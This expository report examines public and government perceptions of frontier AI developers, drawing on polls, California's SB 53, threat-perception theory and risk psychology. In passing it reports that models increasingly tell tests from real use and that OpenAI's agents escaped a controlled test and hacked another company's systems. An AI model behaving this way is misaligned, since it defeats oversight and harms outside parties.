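# How the public and governments judge the danger from frontier AI developers

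## What does it mean to see an AI developer as a threat?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek. Their main products are general-purpose models, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer scientific questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Many citizens and some governments regard these companies as dangerous, in a few cases to the survival of a state or of humanity.

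Scholars of international relations call such a judgement threat perception. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) defines it as one international actor's perception that another actor, or something that actor does, is a threat to its security. The term needs a broader meaning for AI companies, because private citizens judge them as well as governments. Here it means a person's or a government's judgement that some actor may cause serious harm, whether or not the judgement is right.

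### Who the developers are, and why the company matters

Few companies develop frontier AI, largely because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such companies in the United States.

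Legislators need a more precise definition than "near the highest level". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the safety of the most advanced models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A few months earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued against thresholds based on computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. They would rather identify companies by their spending, for example more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

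Besides problems of measurement, Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue for watching the company because its own conduct can create risk. A drug does not usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. It might vet its staff carelessly and let in a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. It might never sell its best model and instead use it in-house to trade on financial markets. They also imagine a company with two models, a very capable agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on dangerous data about them. Someone who tested each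 model alone could miss the risk of the company running them together.

California's legislators accepted part of this reasoning. They require large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that the developers use internally and the public may never see.

Past conduct is another reason to judge the company separately from its product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, alleges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have backed away from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. The allegation helps ARI's campaign for binding federal rules, but if it is even roughly right, citizens have grounds to distrust a developer whose current model has done no harm.

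### Five things people may fear

"Dangerous" can refer to at least five different things about a developer, and people rarely say which they mean.

One danger is misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that both attackers and defenders can use. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

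Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those who run it and does harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a more serious case, where systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could release a system without having seen what it can do.

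Economic harm is more familiar. Workers may lose jobs or wages to AI, though economists disagree about how many will. Bengio and colleagues read the evidence up to the end of 2025 as showing no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A company causes this kind of harm when its product works as advertised and its customers use it legally.

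People may also fear the company's power. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies, with billions of dollars of commerce passing through it every day. They are concerned about accidents and attacks, but such a system can also alarm someone who expects it to run perfectly, because its owner could set the terms on which everyone else trades or learns. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' review, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges AI brings.

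Finally, the perceived threat can come from rivalry between states. The worry is a developer's strength when it belongs to a rival state or is open to that state's pressure, and its weakness when it is a domestic company falling behind a foreign one. Concern about a rival's relative strength has a long history in the study of war. Several of the theorists Miguel surveys hold that a dominant state feels most threatened when the second-ranked state is closing the gap.

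California's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to misuse and loss of control. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. It does not cover mass unemployment or a company's political influence. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so it will not reassure people who fear what a government might do with a developer's models.

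In an invented example, Ruth, a nurse, and Daniel, a retired naval officer, both tell a pollster that Larkfield, an American AI developer, is dangerous. Ruth thinks Larkfield is building something it will not be able to control, and she wants a law that stops it from training larger models until outside testers agree. Daniel thinks Larkfield is too slow and too reluctant to do military work, and that a Chinese competitor will overtake it within the year. He wants fewer rules, quicker permits for data centres and a large defence contract. The pollster records the same answer for both, even though Ruth's law would bring about what Daniel fears and Ruth would think his programme reckless.

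### Whose existence is at stake

An existential threat is a danger to the survival of something, but people use the phrase for different things. AI researchers often mean a threat to humanity's survival, such as a catastrophe that kills everyone, or nearly everyone, worldwide. Governments more often mean a threat to the survival of a state. According to *The perception of migration and migrants as a threat*, a study of fears among European populations, scholars generally understand threats to a state as potential harm to its territorial integrity, its political regime or both. Such a threat becomes existential when it could end the state's independence or its system of government. People can survive such an ending, as Soviet citizens did when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

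Which developers seem threatening depends on which of the two senses is meant. If the threat is to humanity's survival, a careless developer in California is as frightening as a careless one in Hangzhou, and a race between them makes matters worse. If the threat is to the United States' independence and form of government, the Californian company may look like the main protection against the Chinese one. A speaker who blurs the two senses can make a worry about national standing sound as serious as human extinction.

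Both senses also involve far more harm than the law requires to call an event catastrophic. California sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Both the state and the human species would survive an event of that size.

### Capability and intent

The best-known attempt to say what a perceived threat consists of comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 paper of his a rule that defence analysts still use:

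perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is the harm an actor could do if it chose, which for a state in 1958 depended chiefly on its weapons. Intent is the actor's will to do that harm. Both terms are estimates, so the formula describes what the observer believes, and an observer with bad information can feel safe beside an armed enemy. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, the threat is zero if either term is zero, however large the other is.

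Suppose an observer scores capability and intent from 0 to 10 and multiplies them. A neighbour with a capability of 9 and an intent of 1 scores 9, while a weaker neighbour with a capability of 4 and an intent of 5 scores 20 and so seems more threatening. These numbers are made up, and Greenhough rightly calls Singer's equation a quasi-formula. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that when the Cold War ended, the weapons remained but the intent disappeared with the fall of the Soviet Union.

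Intent is usually the harder part of a threat to estimate. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that judging what would count as harm is generally easier than judging whether an adversary will carry out a threat. The schools of thought that Miguel reviews differ largely in how they handle this difficulty. Classical realists assume that any state may turn aggressive, so they judge threats mostly by differences in power. Some liberal writers argue instead that leaders expect hostility from states whose political principles oppose their own. If leaders judge companies the same way, an American official could see a threat in a DeepSeek model but not in an equally capable one from Anthropic.

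Singer made his formula for states, which choose whether to attack, and it fits an AI developer badly. By the formula, a company with enormous capability and no wish to hurt anyone poses zero threat, because its intent is zero. Yet such a company could lose control of a system it meant to be helpful. Thieves could steal its model, or a customer could use it to plan an attack. If its product sold well, it could put a whole profession out of work. Intent in Singer's sense matters mainly when people fear a company's own power or a foreign rival. With a foreign rival, the intent that counts is often that of the government behind the company.

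A simple way to fix Singer's formula is to replace intent with the estimated likelihood that the capability will lead to serious harm, whether through malice, carelessness, theft, technical failure or anything else. This is close to the ordinary risk formula that Greenhough compares with Singer's, probability multiplied by impact. California's lawmakers took a similar approach. Their definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to disaster, regardless of the developer's motives.

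The revised version is harder to apply. An analyst in 1958 could at least try to count missiles, but Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI model will be in practice, so even the capability term is uncertain. People also still use the original version when they ask what a company wants. A chief executive who responds with proof of good intentions may satisfy people who fear a power grab, but people who fear an accident learn nothing from it.

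### How anyone can know what people fear

Nobody can observe a perception directly, so researchers infer it from polls, official statements and actions that require sacrifice. Each kind of evidence can mislead.

Of these, only polls reach large numbers of ordinary citizens. *A Study of International Threat*, Cobb's 1964 master's thesis, was an early attempt to measure perceived threat on a scale. It asked 24 people to mark 24 countries on a 21-point line from safe to dangerous. Communist countries scored higher than non-communist ones, and large countries higher than small ones, but the respondents' nationality affected the scores more than any trait of the countries that Cobb examined. With four people in each group, most of them graduate students at one university, the results can't show what any nation thought. They still warn that a threat score may describe the respondent better than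 the thing being judged. Cobb's scale also gave respondents no way to say what the danger was, which is the problem with Ruth and Daniel. Nor does a poll answer commit anyone to act on it, since a person can call AI companies a grave danger and never think of them again, even when voting.

To gauge how threatened a government feels, researchers study what its officials say. McCormick (1975) used content analysis to estimate how threatened Israelis felt by the Arabs during the conflicts of 1967 and 1973, coding publicly available documents for signs of threat and time pressure. Such statements can be dated and attributed, but they are also made for an audience, so an official may exaggerate a danger to win a budget, or play it down to avoid a panic or keep an investor. The preamble to California's law both promotes AI and warns about it. The legislature first declares that the state leads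 the world in AI, and some lines later mentions "concern" that advanced systems could bring biological attacks and loss of control, without making clear whose concern it is.

Sacrifices are harder to fake than words. A government that gives up money, technology or political support because of a danger probably believes in some danger, but it can be hard to tell which one. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Holding back American companies' products is expensive, so officials who do it must take something seriously. It could be misuse by criminals, the chance that a rival will copy the model, or the leverage that a veto gives them over the company. It is similarly unclear what motivated the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that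 bars a supplier from defence work on the ground that it could endanger security.

Inaction is just as hard to interpret. When California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, it didn't necessarily mean that the state saw little danger in its AI companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that many of the bill's critics objected to its computing-power threshold, and someone could object to that and still be thoroughly alarmed. A year later the state enacted another safety bill, SB 53.

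## How dangerous does the public think AI developers are?

Most Americans in autumn 2026 are worried about AI, and most distrust its developers. It is less clear how many expect a catastrophe, because poll results range from 17% to 73% depending on the question. The recent evidence is mostly American, and much of it comes from a few weeks of heavy news coverage of AI. In September a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for development to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of the companies' appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

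### Concern in September and October 2026

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", in the release's wording. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which adds up to the 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, gives the number of respondents as 1,202.

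Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how big a risk there was that the growth of AI would lead to various outcomes. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's account of the poll carried by The Pulse of NH, reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater economic inequality. Human extinction was the lowest of these, at 33%, though about as many people (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, rather than from people who volunteered to take surveys. The margin of error is 2 points, or 2.8 for questions asked of only half the sample.

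Other polls from the same weeks also found that most people were worried. CBS News and the pollster YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

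Responses to even a question as simple as that one depend on the answers offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, reports almost the same share for "too quickly", 63%. But only 19% told Pew that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, because 16% said they weren't sure. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as undecided. Much happened in the eight months between the surveys, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest that without a "not sure" option, people who would have chosen it mostly say "about right" or "too slow", and that the majority who say "too quickly" doesn't depend on them.

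### "Concerned", "could" and "high risk"

The share of Americans who could fairly be described as seeing AI as a grave danger was 73% in the Quinnipiac poll, 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 33% in the ABC poll, all within about a month of one another. Most of the difference is probably due to the questions asked.

People can be "concerned" about something they consider unlikely. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to report concern, since a respondent only has to be bothered by a possibility. Nearly half of the 73% were also only somewhat concerned. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) shows a similar split from the summer of 2025. Of 1,509 adults, 21% were extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The share who were concerned is 69% if the "somewhat" group is included and 41% if it is not.

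"Could" refers to possibility and specifies no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. The event in the Reuters/Ipsos question is also different, since an AI system might get out of control and do limited, short-lived damage without wiping out humanity. Answers to this kind of question have barely changed in three years. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation, although the question was not the same as October's.

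Asking people whether a risk is "high" at least addresses the size of the danger, but each respondent decides what counts as high. Most passengers would call a one-in-twenty chance of a plane crash a very high risk and refuse to board, even though they would expect the plane to land safely.

Ruth, the invented nurse who fears that Larkfield will lose control of what it is building, might put the chance of AI ending humanity at 5%. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control. She might tell ABC's pollster "high risk" if she compares 5% with the chance of a plane crashing, or something milder if she compares it with the chance of losing a coin toss. All three percentages could therefore include Ruth, even though she believes that humanity will very probably survive.

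Graded answers give a better idea of how many people go further than Ruth. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. In total, 37% saw at least a significant risk and 63% at least a moderate one. The 37% is close to ABC's "high risk" figure and the 63% is close to the "could" figure, so the polls contradict one another less than their headlines suggest.

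In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the September warnings. Jain (2026) discusses the result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Answer about AI | Share | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
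| At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | 63% | September | The Blaze |
| It could get out of control (voters only) | 62% | October | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Very concerned that it could threaten human survival | 38% | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a significant risk that it destroys humanity | 37% | September | The Blaze |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | October | The Pulse of NH |
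| Human extinction because of it is likely (voters only) | 27% | May to June | Jain |
| It will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | September | The Blaze |

Only the last two rows come close to measuring expectation. Based on them, perhaps 17% to 27% of Americans say they expect AI to end humanity, and the true share is probably below a third. Even these figures may be too high, because some people click through online surveys without reading, and their answers inflate any option that few people sincerely hold. The Argument's question, as Jain reports it, also had no deadline, so a voter thinking of the year 2500 could have answered "likely". About a quarter of Americans are not worried about human survival. Many others, perhaps half the population, consider the danger real but don't predict that AI will end humanity.

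The same people can give quite different answers within one interview. In an August 2025 survey, Government Technology reports, 47% said AI was bad for humanity, 58% feared that it "could risk the future of humankind" and 67% feared "uncontrollable consequences". Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives a fuller version of the last item, which was that AI *will* have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately won't be able to control. More people agreed with this than with the item about the future of humankind, even though "will" is stronger than "could". The vagueness of "consequences" seems to have mattered more than the verb, since the word can cover anything from a stock market crash to a bad school essay.

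Surveys tend to find less concern when people choose from a list of harms. In late 2025, Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms and asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally, then to say how worried they were. Anthropic (2026) reports that majorities were worried about only three: job loss (64%), cognitive dependency, or people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Only a minority worried about AI "going rogue". A few months earlier, 69% had told Verasight that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. The word "personally" and the 19 other harms probably drew people's attention to problems closer to their own lives, since it's unlikely that so many people became less worried between August and November.

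### Which danger people have in mind

Americans worry more about misuse than about loss of control, two of the five dangers that people may see in a developer. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS didn't make respondents choose, and more of them worried about people using AI models for harm than about models acting by themselves. On Anthropic's list, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked ahead of AI going rogue. This result is probably solid because it held across three question formats, which is rare in this field.

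It is less clear who people imagine misusing AI. Quinnipiac's "humans" could be criminals, a foreign army, the US government or the executives of an AI company. The most widespread fear in the ABC poll, "AI hacking secure computer systems", may mean thieves using AI or an AI system breaking in without orders. Americans had recently heard of a case of the second kind. The Straits Times recounts that OpenAI revealed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Some of the 73% who see a high risk of hacking may therefore be thinking of loss of control.

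Worry about economic harm is at least as widespread as either. Job loss was the top concern in every state in Anthropic's survey, and the second in the ABC poll. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the same interview he brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots set out to kill everybody. Pollsters would find him worried whether they asked about jobs or killer robots, but they might report his views quite differently depending on which they asked about.

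Many people who call AI unsafe also mean something fairly mundane, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, rather than a threat to human survival. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 Americans by Civiqs, an online polling company, between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave, in their own words, were that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it and that nobody controls or regulates it enough.

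The public is less worried than many officials about falling behind a rival state. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China.

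### Distrust of the companies

People's opinion of a technology can differ from their opinion of its makers. Most people who worry about a dangerous virus are glad that laboratories study it, and many patients take a medicine they trust from a manufacturer they consider greedy. Questions about AI companies should therefore be considered separately from questions about AI.

Quinnipiac asked how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot, while 21% said some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. More people had no trust in the leaders than gave the most worried answer about human survival (38%). In total, 73% were concerned about survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. These shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of people were in both groups.

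In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, but only 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society. So at least 34% doubted the companies' precautions without saying that AI was already doing harm. This difference is partly about timing rather than distrust, since one question concerns harm that may come and the other concerns the present. Still, a developer can't expect to win people over just by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet.

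The clearest evidence about motives comes from a May 2026 poll in which CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use" for each of four purposes. 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances and 68% to make tasks easier for people (CBS News, 2026). Because 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% must have believed the companies were after both power and scientific progress. These people seem to see benefits in AI even though they think its developers want more power.

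The CBS survey shows that many people suspect AI developers of wanting power, but it does not show that all 78% feel threatened. People might answer similarly about banks or oil companies, and respondents did not have to say how much power the developers would gain or what they would do with it.

Anthropic's own survey is by far the largest source on trust. Anthropic paid for it and has an interest in the result. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, using quotas and weights to match the population of each state. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. No other institution listed scored lower, though state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%) were close. Independent experts scored 43%.

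A company has little reason to invent a result like that about its own industry, which makes the 15% more believable. However, Anthropic chose the questions it published, and it recommends its own policy proposals as a response to the results. The large sample reduces the margin of error to 0.6 points, but it can't correct for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

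The 15% is a share of all respondents, including those who skipped the question or said they didn't know, so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust AI companies. The companies also trail the federal government by only five points, and Americans seem reluctant to leave AI to any powerful institution. Future of Life Institute (2025), from a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, has a similar ranking. Its respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, with the companies in fourth place. Anthropic and the institute want different things from the public, so it is reassuring that both found scientists near the top and developers well below them.

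### Outside the United States

American distrust should not be taken as typical of the world. In February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG published a study of attitudes in 17 countries, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports how many people in some of them had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI:

| Country | Confident in government's ability to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| China | 86% |
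| India | 70% |
| Singapore | 60% |
| United States | 49% |
| Japan | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 45% |

These figures are almost four years old and predate nearly every AI model in use today. They also concern governments rather than developers. A Chinese citizen might have considered AI very dangerous and still felt safe because they believed the state would control the companies. That would fit with KPMG's finding that 71% of people across the 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. If so, people in different countries disagreed less about whether there was a danger than about whether anyone would deal with it.

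China's 86% may be partly due to people hesitating to tell a stranger that their government can't handle a task. Survey researchers can't easily distinguish confidence from caution, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the share who are confident. Caution is a weaker explanation for India's 70%, which is still far above the American figure.

Newer surveys cover more countries, but online interviewing makes their samples less representative in some of them. In a study for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including India, between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Online interviews leave out few people in a rich country, but in India they exclude a large population without regular internet access, who have had little chance to form a view of a chatbot or the company behind it. Comparisons between Indians and Americans in such surveys are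 therefore comparisons between internet users in the two countries.

Americans' confidence in their own government has not recovered since KPMG's study. In the May 2026 CBS survey, two-thirds said that US government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) adds that this group was especially likely to expect AI to cost jobs. Americans who distrust the developers thus often have no faith in the government that might restrain them, which may make the same developer look more dangerous to Americans than to people in China.

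### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

AI has low salience, meaning that few voters give it much weight when they think about politics or vote. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. By Jain's figures, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2%, some 60 of the 3,008 respondents, who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. Most of the 6% therefore had other reasons for their choice, possibly jobs, data centres or the contest with China.

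Jain's title attributes this to voters not caring. Alternatively, many of the 27% may not quite mean it, and may say "likely" to tell a pollster that AI makes them uneasy. Jain also suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then shift quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans, because voters reacted only after it happened.

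Helplessness may also play a part. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI. A voter who feels that way has good reason to use a top-two answer on something politicians might fix, such as the price of food. AI is also only one of several threats that people associate with human extinction. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

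The 6% figure predates the September warnings and may have risen since. By October AI had become an issue in several major election races, though largely because of data centres, the huge collections of computers that AI companies use. In the ABC poll, 72% of adults opposed a new one in their own community. People can vote against a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without thinking about what the models inside might do, so the campaigns are weak evidence that fear of the developers has become a voting issue. People who do want to vote on that fear have no obvious party to support. When ABC's pollsters asked which party people trusted to handle AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither.

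## What makes public alarm rise or fall?

Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet many people feel less safe near a reactor than in a car. Since the 1970s, psychologists have explained such mismatches by pointing to qualities of a hazard other than its death toll, such as whether people choose to face it and whether it could kill many of them at once. AI has several of the qualities that frighten people most, which helps explain why it alarms people it has never harmed. These qualities do not explain why alarm rose between 2025 and early 2026 and then barely moved after a startling incident in July.

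### Dread and the unknown

In a 1978 study, the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm because it measures judgements of risk on rating scales and then looks for patterns in the ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber closely repeated the study in 2013 and described their work in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

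Participants in both studies rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered the harm: whether people face the risk voluntarily, how far skill or care can prevent injury, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or many at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people feel a gut-level dread of the hazard. The other four covered knowledge and time: how new the risk is, how long the harm takes to appear, how well the people exposed understand the risk, and how well scientists do.

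Many of these scales overlap. A hazard that people call new, for instance, usually also scores as poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses such correlations to replace many scales with a few underlying ones, called factors. With two factors, the standardised rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* is roughly

rating(i, j) ≈ a(j) × F1(i) + b(j) × F2(i)

F1(i) and F2(i) are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The loadings, a(j) and b(j), are the correlations between scale *j* and each factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In the 2013 data, the gut-dread scale loaded 0.90 on one factor and −0.20 on the other, so together the factors account for 0.81 + 0.04, or 85%, of the variation in gut dread across the 30 items.

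Researchers name a factor after the rating scales that correlate strongly with it. "Dread" describes hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and deadly. "Unknown" describes hazards that seem new and poorly understood, with harm that appears late. In 1978 the two factors were harder to separate, because ratings of dread and catastrophe correlated with both. Nuclear power was already an outlier on both factors, though their names became standard only in later work.

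For the repeat, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. The new ranking of the 30 items by risk correlated at 0.83 with the old one, and the ratings again produced two similar factors. Dread now accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. Nuclear power still had the highest dread score but came only tenth on the unknown factor. They suggest that people had learned more about these technologies and that round-the-clock news had made dread more important. They rightly treat the comparison with 1978 as rough, because the new sample had only 75 participants.

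One of their results contradicts the popular idea that people fear whatever they do not understand. They predicted each item's perceived risk from its two factor scores:

perceived risk ≈ 35.3 − 4.5 × unknown + 4.4 × dread

As expected, participants rated the hazards they dreaded more as riskier, but they rated less familiar hazards as less risky. This is probably because handguns, smoking and cars, whose dangers are well known, were among the items with the highest risk scores. Participants were also judging the risk of dying from things that already existed, so these patterns may not hold for a technology whose worst effects lie in the future. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that novelty alone makes people afraid of AI.

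People who perceived a risk did not always want it reduced. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average they considered the current risk roughly acceptable. They wanted cars, which scored lower, to be roughly five to eight times safer. In 1978, people had mostly wanted the greatest reductions for the hazards they considered most dangerous. The handgun result resembles Jain's finding about voters who expect extinction from AI but give other issues priority.

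### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

Pollsters rarely use the nine scales, but many of their questions about AI touch on one of them, so the answers give a rough idea of where the public would place AI. On catastrophe, a third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction. On control, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in early March 2026, 52% of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The risk is also largely involuntary. People can refuse to use a chatbot, but they can't stop an employer from replacing them with one or an AI agent from breaking into their bank. Involuntary risks also draw attention to the developer, since someone must be imposing them.

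AI probably scores high on the unknown factor too. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Specialists are also uncertain, as Bengio and colleagues' warning about unreliable safety tests shows. By contrast, participants in the 2013 study thought that science understood all 30 of the older hazards fairly well.

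AI may therefore be where nuclear power was in 1978, high on both dimensions. But "AI" covers a wider range of things than "nuclear power" does. Using a chatbot to draft a letter is voluntary, familiar and almost never fatal, and people would probably rate it much like using a home appliance. An agent that breaks into computers without orders seems far closer to a reactor. When pollsters ask about "AI", each respondent chooses which of these to think about, and a week of alarming news can change that choice. The share who are worried could then rise even if nobody's view of the chatbot or the agent has changed.

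### How alarm spreads and fades

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why an event that experts consider minor can provoke a strong public reaction. They compared news of a hazard to a signal that passes through "amplification stations": scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists, opinion leaders and friends. Each selects part of the message, interprets it, attaches values or symbols to it and passes on a changed version. People then act on what they have heard, which has further consequences, such as lost sales, protests or new rules.

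Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant. It also led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. The researchers add that it may even have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. An accident at one AI developer could likewise hurt companies that had nothing to do with it.

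The same process can also reduce public alarm. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented dangers that worried the public relatively little.

Their framework is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one, and they presented it as a first step towards a theory. They deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, but amplification has to be measured against some baseline, and in practice they use the assessments of technical experts. That works fairly well for radon, but AI researchers disagree so much about the chance of a catastrophe that it is hard to say whether the public is amplifying their message or playing it down.

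Vaccines are a clearer case of amplification. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that vaccinations scored higher on both dread and the unknown than they had in 1978, although vaccines had become safer and more effective. Participants thought that scientists understood the risks of vaccines much better than the people receiving them did, and this gap was wider than for any other item. Loud public argument seems to have influenced perceptions more than scientific agreement did.

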